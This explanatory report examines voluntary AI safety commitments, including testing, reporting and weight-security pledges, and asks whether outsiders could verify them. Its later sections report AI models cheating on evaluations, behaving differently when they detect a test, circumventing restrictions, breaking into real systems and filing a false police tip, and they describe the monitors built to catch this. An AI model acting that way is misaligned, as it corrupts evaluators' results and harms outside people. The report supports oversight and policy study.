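# Voluntary AI commitments on pre-release testing, public reporting and weight security: what developers agreed to and whether it could be checked

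## What developers agreed to, and when

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by AI developers, usually made at a government's request. No law requires them, and breaking one carries no direct penalty. The first large set dates from 21 July 2023, when seven American companies agreed with the White House to test their strongest models, publish reports on them, share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and protect the models from theft. Developers have since signed several more sets, most recently in Washington in September 2026.

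A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each set of commitments defines the term differently. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things to find its weaknesses. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers usually report the results in a system card (or model card), published with the model, that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

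### The White House pledges

The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document with a preamble and eight numbered pledges. Pledges 1 and 2 fall under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and 5 to 8 under trust. Pledges 1, 2, 3 and 6 cover testing, information sharing, weight security and public reporting, respectively. The rest cover rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

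Under pledge 1, companies commit to internal and external red-teaming. They are to build a testing regime that draws on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
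- societal risks such as bias

The pledge sets no minimum amount of testing and no result that would stop a release. It also does not contain the word "before". The preamble mentions making products safe before the public gets them, and the White House announcement of a second round of signatures, in September 2023, described the pledge as testing "before their release". A company that red-teamed a model in the week after launch would violate the preamble and the announcement's description, but arguably not the numbered pledge.

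In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI shortly after the announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that the pledges don't explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. Senior managers need not see the results before they decide, and outside experts may get an early version of the model that changes further before public release.

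The title of Pledge 2 cautiously commits companies to "work toward" information sharing with each other and with governments. The only definite action it requires is establishing or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) did so within five days by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ee and O'Brien noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. The wording on governments is much looser. Companies will "engage closely" with them "as appropriate", and the pledge does not specify what a government should receive, or when.

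Pledge 3 covers the weights of models that a company has not released. The company agrees to treat them as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The insider programme should match the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those poorly could meet the pledge with a weak programme. The pledge also allows each company to publish its weights, as Meta had already done with some of its advanced models. Ee and O'Brien listed the lack of guidance on whether to publish among the most notable omissions.

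Pledge 6 made system cards a public obligation, at least on paper. Companies commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, the limits in performance that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception has a sound reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself help someone build one, but the company alone decides what is responsible to disclose. The pledge also sets no deadline, so a company could publish its report three months after launch and still comply.

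Pledges 1 and 6 both apply to public releases, a condition that had become harder to apply by 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. A model that goes only to selected users is hard to call a major public release, so the 2023 wording did not clearly oblige Anthropic to test Mythos Preview or publish a report on it, even though the pledges were meant for just this sort of model.

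### Who signed

Companies joined in three rounds. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven that joined in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety* reported Apple's signature on 26 July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's company xAI never joined, and neither did any Chinese developer.

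### Which models the pledges cover

The July and September signatories signed different texts. The eight pledges kept their titles, but the scope clause changed, and that clause determines whether pledges 1, 3 and 6 apply to a given model.

The July pledges applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company".

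Suppose a single score could rank all models. The best model anyone has released scores 80, and a smaller developer whose own best scores 60 releases a new one that scores 70. Under the July wording, the pledges don't cover the new model because it scores below the best model released by anyone, so the developer owes neither red-teaming nor a report. The September wording does cover it, because it scores higher than the developer's own previous best. The July clause might never have covered any release from firms such as Adobe or Salesforce, which were not competing to build the strongest general model.

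The September clause has a gap too, because it can exclude the most capable model on the market. It compares a new model with the best one the company has produced, released or not. If the leading developer has an unreleased model that scores 95, it might sell a cheaper one that scores 85 and still beats everything else on the market. The July wording would cover the cheaper model, but the September wording would not, because the company has already produced a better one.

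Both versions also use undefined terms. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case every model since then that is stronger than GPT-4 is covered. It could equally mean the date of each new release, in which case only a model that takes the overall lead is covered, and a company that always comes a close second never has a covered model. "Overall more powerful" has no specified measure either. If a new model is far better than its rivals at finding software flaws but no better at anything else, its developer decides whether it is more powerful overall.

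The White House also let the September signatories add qualifiers. They will attend to the five risk areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is reasonable for a firm that makes image software. Red-teaming and information sharing must now be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, so a signatory could cite a customer confidentiality clause as its reason for keeping a finding private.

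### How long they last

In both texts, the companies use the same sentence to say that they intend to keep their promises until there are binding rules on "substantially the same issues". Neither text has an expiry date. Nothing in the wording released the companies when the administration changed in January 2025, although the documents are now on an archive site for the Biden White House, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

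It is harder to tell when the pledges would end. The clause on their duration does not specify whose regulations would replace them, so a company could argue that a European or Californian law had already released it, and a critic could reply that only a federal law would. The clause also uses "intend", a weaker verb than "commit", which appears often elsewhere in the document. In July 2023 the White House clearly expected regulation to follow soon. It called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and announced that it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

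### The later commitments

Governments and companies have added to the list almost every year. The table sets out the main instruments after the first White House round.

| Instrument | Date | Companies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's voluntary code on generative AI | September 2023 | Canadian and foreign firms | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, publication of abilities and limits |
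| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Open to any developer of advanced AI | Testing, public reports, information sharing, security of weights |
| Bletchley testing statement | November 2023 | Ten company names | Collaboration with governments on testing |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Published safety frameworks with risk thresholds, plus the eight White House pledges in short form |
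| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Global and Indian developers | Data on AI use, evaluations across languages |
| US testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | Order in June 2026, framework in August | Open to frontier developers | Government access to models before release |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Six | Internal controls, external auditors, board committees |

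The Canadian and G7 codes largely overlap with the American pledges, and in September 2023 the White House presented its commitments as a complement to the G7 process. The Bletchley and Seoul texts introduced new elements.

**Bletchley.** In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where it launched the AI Safety Institute, a state testing body renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. The press generally understood companies to have promised pre-deployment access at Bletchley, meaning that a government body or outside evaluator would get access to a model before its release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, for instance, said several firms had agreed to open their models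 to the institute for testing.

In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies and eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen. The statement does not commit companies to share models before release, or specify which models they would share, with whom or how far in advance. Anyone who later wanted to accuse a company of breaking such a promise would have to rely on what politicians and executives told reporters.

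**Seoul.** The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 are the most detailed of the voluntary texts. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additions in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then, Chinese developers other than Zhipu had been "conspicuously absent" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

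The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as too dangerous, and what it will then do. The Seoul text sets out what belongs in one:

- The company assesses risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately mitigates them. Many companies have chosen capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.
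- It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, including through security for unreleased weights.
- If it cannot do so, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last of these goes well beyond the White House pledges, which never mention stopping. How much it constrains a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself with government input "as appropriate". A note at the end of the document says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

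The Seoul signatories also affirmed eight current best practices, which repeat the White House's eight pledges in shortened form and nearly the same order. Developers in France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates therefore took on the American promises, with a wider scope. The Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it covers a model that only equals the leader, which the White House text of July 2023 did not. Neither text covers the 70-point model in the example above.

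The Seoul text gives companies some discretion over openness. They agreed to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society. Whatever they hold back should go to trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. AGORA's copy includes a passage that lets companies change their approach if they publicly give their reasons.

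The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Around that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that at least six signatories had no published framework and twelve had one, though xAI's was only a draft.

The next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, added no company pledges on dangerous-capability testing or safety reports. According to Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Paris broadened the agenda to the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, and by New Delhi in February 2026 the focus was adoption and development. Companies did make a set of promises in New Delhi, which Fortune (2026) classed as safety commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported that they committed to advance understanding of how people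 use AI, to help inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to evaluate models across languages and contexts. Such evaluations are useful, but they have little bearing on whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

The United States returned to voluntary promises in 2026, under a president who had come to office hostile to AI regulation. In June, the White House set up a voluntary testing scheme through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before they go to trusted partners, and nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence. Officials finished the framework setting out the terms of cooperation in August, but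 on 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not made it public.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. The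 external auditor is the main new element, since the 2023 White House pledges provided for outside testing of models but not for outside checks on the companies themselves. The accord got its first dates in early December. The six are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

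### Four questions to put to a pledge

A pledge is verifiable if someone outside the company could detect a breach, either from public documents or through access the company has granted. The pledges in the texts above vary considerably in how verifiable they are, often within a single document, and four questions help show the differences.

*Does the text state a condition that can be judged met or unmet?* Pledge 2's commitment to join a forum does, because a company either is a member or isn't, but nobody can judge whether weights are stored in "an appropriately secure" place until someone settles what is appropriate.

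Anyone can notice a breach of a reporting commitment when a company launches a major model without a system card. But if the company breaches a security commitment by letting two hundred engineers copy weights that only twenty of them need, the public won't find out unless the weights leak or an employee talks.

A government institute with early access to a model may learn things that a journalist cannot, and an auditor inside the company may learn more than either. The Seoul exception for sensitive information widens this gap, because the most revealing details go to governments rather than the public.

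None of the White House or Seoul texts sets a penalty for a breach. Neither does the September 2026 accord, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues quote a line from it that leaves room for legal requirements: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

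## Testing models before release

Several of the other pledges depend on this one, because a company must test a model before it can publish the results or warn a government about them. The 2023 text lists five risk areas and calls for independent experts, but otherwise leaves each company to decide how long to test, which tests to run, what counts as a failure and what to do after one.

It made sense to leave companies some freedom in how they tested. In the White House text they described safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry" and promised to advance it, and any list of required tests from July 2023 would soon have been out of date. Anthropic's own safety framework, for example, at first relied on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that approach in October 2024 because its most accurate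 tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. But the commitments could still have set a minimum testing period and required companies to delay a launch after a bad result.

### How a company tests a model

Test programmes differ between developers, but they generally run from choosing a version of the model to deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview is one example. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest, includes some of the figures from the model's system card.

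Testers first have to choose which version of a model to test, because the model changes throughout training and companies often start testing before training ends. Testers may also want a version with its safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The choice can change the results considerably. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. An evaluator who saw only an early version might have tested a worse-behaved model than the one customers received.

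Next, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model that fails a task once may succeed with better instructions, software tools, more computing time or repeated attempts. If it solves a task in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the ability, while 25 independent attempts have about a 93% chance. Attackers can try as often as they like, so a test with weak elicitation underestimates the danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks, only seven of which included an intention to test models at full ability.

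Much of the measurement uses automated tasks that software can score. In the UK AISI's cyber tests, for instance, a model has to break into systems or take programs apart to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. Other tasks measure how a model behaves. On one test of reckless behaviour in the Mythos Preview system card, the final version of the model had a total failure rate of 0.8%, against 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. On a harder test, in which testers wrote the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in coding tasks 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's results differed so much between the two tests that readers need a description of the set-up to interpret either figure.

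Automated scoring works less well for biology because testers cannot let a model carry the task through to the end. Companies bring in specialists to question the model and judge its answers, and some run uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, included uplift trials with novices, tasks on obtaining pathogens and a public set of laboratory questions.

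Someone then has to compare the results with a threshold. Suppose that 3 of 20 novices (15%) complete a practice laboratory task without the model, and 9 of another 20 (45%) complete it with the model. Deciding whether that counts as "significant" help takes judgement, and with groups of twenty, part of the difference could be due to chance.

If the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards and tests those too. Anthropic guards against chemical and biological misuse with classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Its testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these safeguards, and the company rewards outsiders who find one. One of its goals for more advanced models is to have an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme combined.

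The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to certain customers, rather than withholding it entirely, and urged them not to leave it unmonitored. It wrote in the risk report that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's automated monitoring had found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 100 per million completions and behaving clearly dishonestly in fewer than 2 per million. Those rates are low, but a system that produces ten million completions a day could still circumvent restrictions hundreds of times a day.

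By the time of the risk report, Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. The 2023 pledge applies to public releases, so it did not require testing before that internal use.

### What counts as too dangerous

The Seoul thresholds gave companies a point at which to stop, which the 2023 pledge did not. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

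The thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. The table compares how three companies define a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, using Anthropic's July 2026 framework and the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that METR quoted.

| Framework | The threshold | Compared with what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated for this threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
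| OpenAI, version 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Internal governance bodies |

All three definitions depend on an adjective or adverb that no test can score. Microsoft also uses qualitative thresholds, citing flexibility. xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely more on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily. But a benchmark score may not reflect the danger it is meant to measure. A model might answer written biology questions better than most scientists but guide laboratory work poorly, or answer the questions poorly but guide laboratory work well. A company that commits to a particular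 score may therefore halt a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

The comparison column matters because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points over the one before. No single model looks like a large step, yet after six generations the rate has risen by thirty points. A fixed baseline makes the total increase visible. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, and for its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

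Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a definition that anyone can apply. The company will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that plausibly involve AI doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a model's effective scale grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

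Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that greatly speeding up research with AI tools would not count as crossing the threshold if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress level. Its reason was that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That aim is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach at a company that already uses its own models heavily. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

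At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final judgement on a risk report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

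### The promises that changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic also committed to specific testing methods, including spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous level of ability.

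Anthropic loosened the details first. In October 2024 it replaced both figures with general requirements, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and in March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It now considered the requirement needlessly complex, since dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups.

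Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company said the new version drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Under the old version, according to Semafor, training would stop once a model reached a threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and places the stricter standards in the recommendations.

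Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", although it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

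Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

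Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic, a close race against careless rivals. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it commits to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions in its conditional promises apply, so outsiders would struggle to hold it to them.

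After the rewrite, the blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made versions of it. It justifies an exception once a race has actually begun, but it is a weaker reason to give up the general promise before then.

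The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised at Seoul, although the company explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. A signatory can therefore follow the procedure for making changes and still end up committed to much less than it originally promised.

OpenAI dealt with the same worry differently. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, it still promises by default not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. In principle, an outsider could notice if OpenAI used this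 clause without announcing it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell when Anthropic's conditional promises apply. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. By then the framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

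A company can also pause without having promised to. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 and moved teams to security work until they met security criteria. OpenAI had also paused or slowed some training and releases. Neither company stopped development. These pauses support Anthropic's claim that it still takes pausing seriously, but they followed incidents, whereas the 2023 promise was supposed to halt training before a dangerous model caused any.

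### What weakens the tests

A test can only support a release decision if it measures the right model properly, and several things get in the way.

Evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one the public will use. In its cyber tests, the UK AISI has switched off the developer's safeguards and allowed internet access to find the most the model can do, conditions that AISI said don't reflect how companies make their models available. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it cannot show whether the safeguards on the released version work.

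Time for testing is also short. In 2024 Anthropic relaxed its schedule for full assessments from every three months to every six, because the faster schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The UK AISI has warned that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks needed to get reliable results.

Cheating has made those checks longer. The institute published its findings on the problem in July 2026 in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defined cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. An automated monitor, itself a language model, went through the record of each cyber test looking for attempts. All five models had tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested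 for cheating cheated*, gave the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

That is about 67 runs for GPT-5.4 and 37 for Mythos Preview. The true figures may be higher, because the monitor probably missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute suspected that training methods matter more than ability. A set-up error made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

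Cheating can mislead a company or government reading the results by inflating a model's score. If a model appears to solve 40 tasks out of 100 but looked up eight of the answers, its real score is 32. The institute reads test records by hand to catch this, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated a result it has published. It could not rely on asking the models, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, covers the same problem at CAISI.

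Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios. The model's responses had often included remarks that the situations looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in reality. Withholding the results was honest, but it left readers without a usable result from the test.

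Claude Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat more safely when it suspected it was being tested, according to Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and argued that it could still find important problems through better tests, study of the model's internal workings and observation of real use. That defence is plausible if the other evidence is good, but it means that test results alone are no longer enough to show that the model is safe.

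Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. After a model broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through it. Anthropic found that they took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier model, though still at concerning rates. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real network, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as had already happened.

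### Tests that reached the real world

Several safety tests in 2026 affected people and organisations outside the companies that ran them. On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its models had broken into real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

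Anthropic had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four. A wider search covered some 481 million records, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no others as serious. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it long after releasing that model, so it could not have considered the incident in the release decision.

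The UK AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The internet connection was deliberate, which was standard practice at the time, but the institute has since ended that practice.

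On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases from its evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four types. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins and judged their effects minimal.

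On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model on the market since 2025, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was taking a test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police did not need privileged access to see the tip, but they had no reason to connect it with an AI test until Anthropic told them.

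Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and began changing Claude's training to make this behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

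Anthropic had already tightened its test environments after the summer's break-ins. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of its test environment to reach outside systems, although models had made use of several set-up errors.

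These changes make testing safer for everyone else but may make it less informative. Without live web access, the setting is less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers can build convincing copies of websites, but a short testing window may not leave enough time.

### What an outsider can confirm

Anyone can check whether a company reported a test by comparing its system card with the 2023 pledge and noting which of the five risk areas have no results. If the company publishes both a score and a numerical threshold, readers can compare them.

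Readers usually can't tell whether the test was adequate, because a score doesn't show how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability or whether anyone read the records for signs of cheating. Companies sometimes publish these details, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

It is harder still to establish whether testing finished before executives decided to release a model, because a system card published on launch day would look the same either way. Anthropic publishes fuller risk reports every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its releases. The company has also promised a third-party review roughly once a year, which could in principle establish whether staff completed the required steps before a decision. That review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so the company would pass even if it ran a poor test, as long as it ran the test on time.

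## Giving governments early access to models

A system card can't prove that a developer tested a model before deciding to release it. A government that received the model a month before release can at least confirm that date and compare its own results with the company's. Early access could therefore help to check several of the other pledges, but neither the 2023 White House text nor the Bletchley statement requires it. Access depends on separate agreements between developers and the American and British testing bodies.

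### How a company shares a model

A developer and a government first sign an agreement so that they don't have to negotiate again before each launch. The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The centre's current agreements let it evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and carry out related research, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

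The developer then chooses which version to hand over. According to NIST, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 55 of those 60. A tester would see five successes with the public version and 60 with the version without safeguards. The second figure is closer to what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. A government needs both figures to judge a release, because together they show what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block.

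Testing can take place in classified environments, and officials from several agencies can take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the centre convenes. Classified testing is useful because officials checking a model's answer about a nuclear weapon may have to compare it with secret information, which can't go onto a company's ordinary servers.

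NIST's announcement doesn't mention a minimum period of access, so a company can say it gave early access whether it hands over its model two months before launch or three days before. In three days, a tester can run automated tasks but will struggle to organise a laboratory study or read hundreds of test records by hand.

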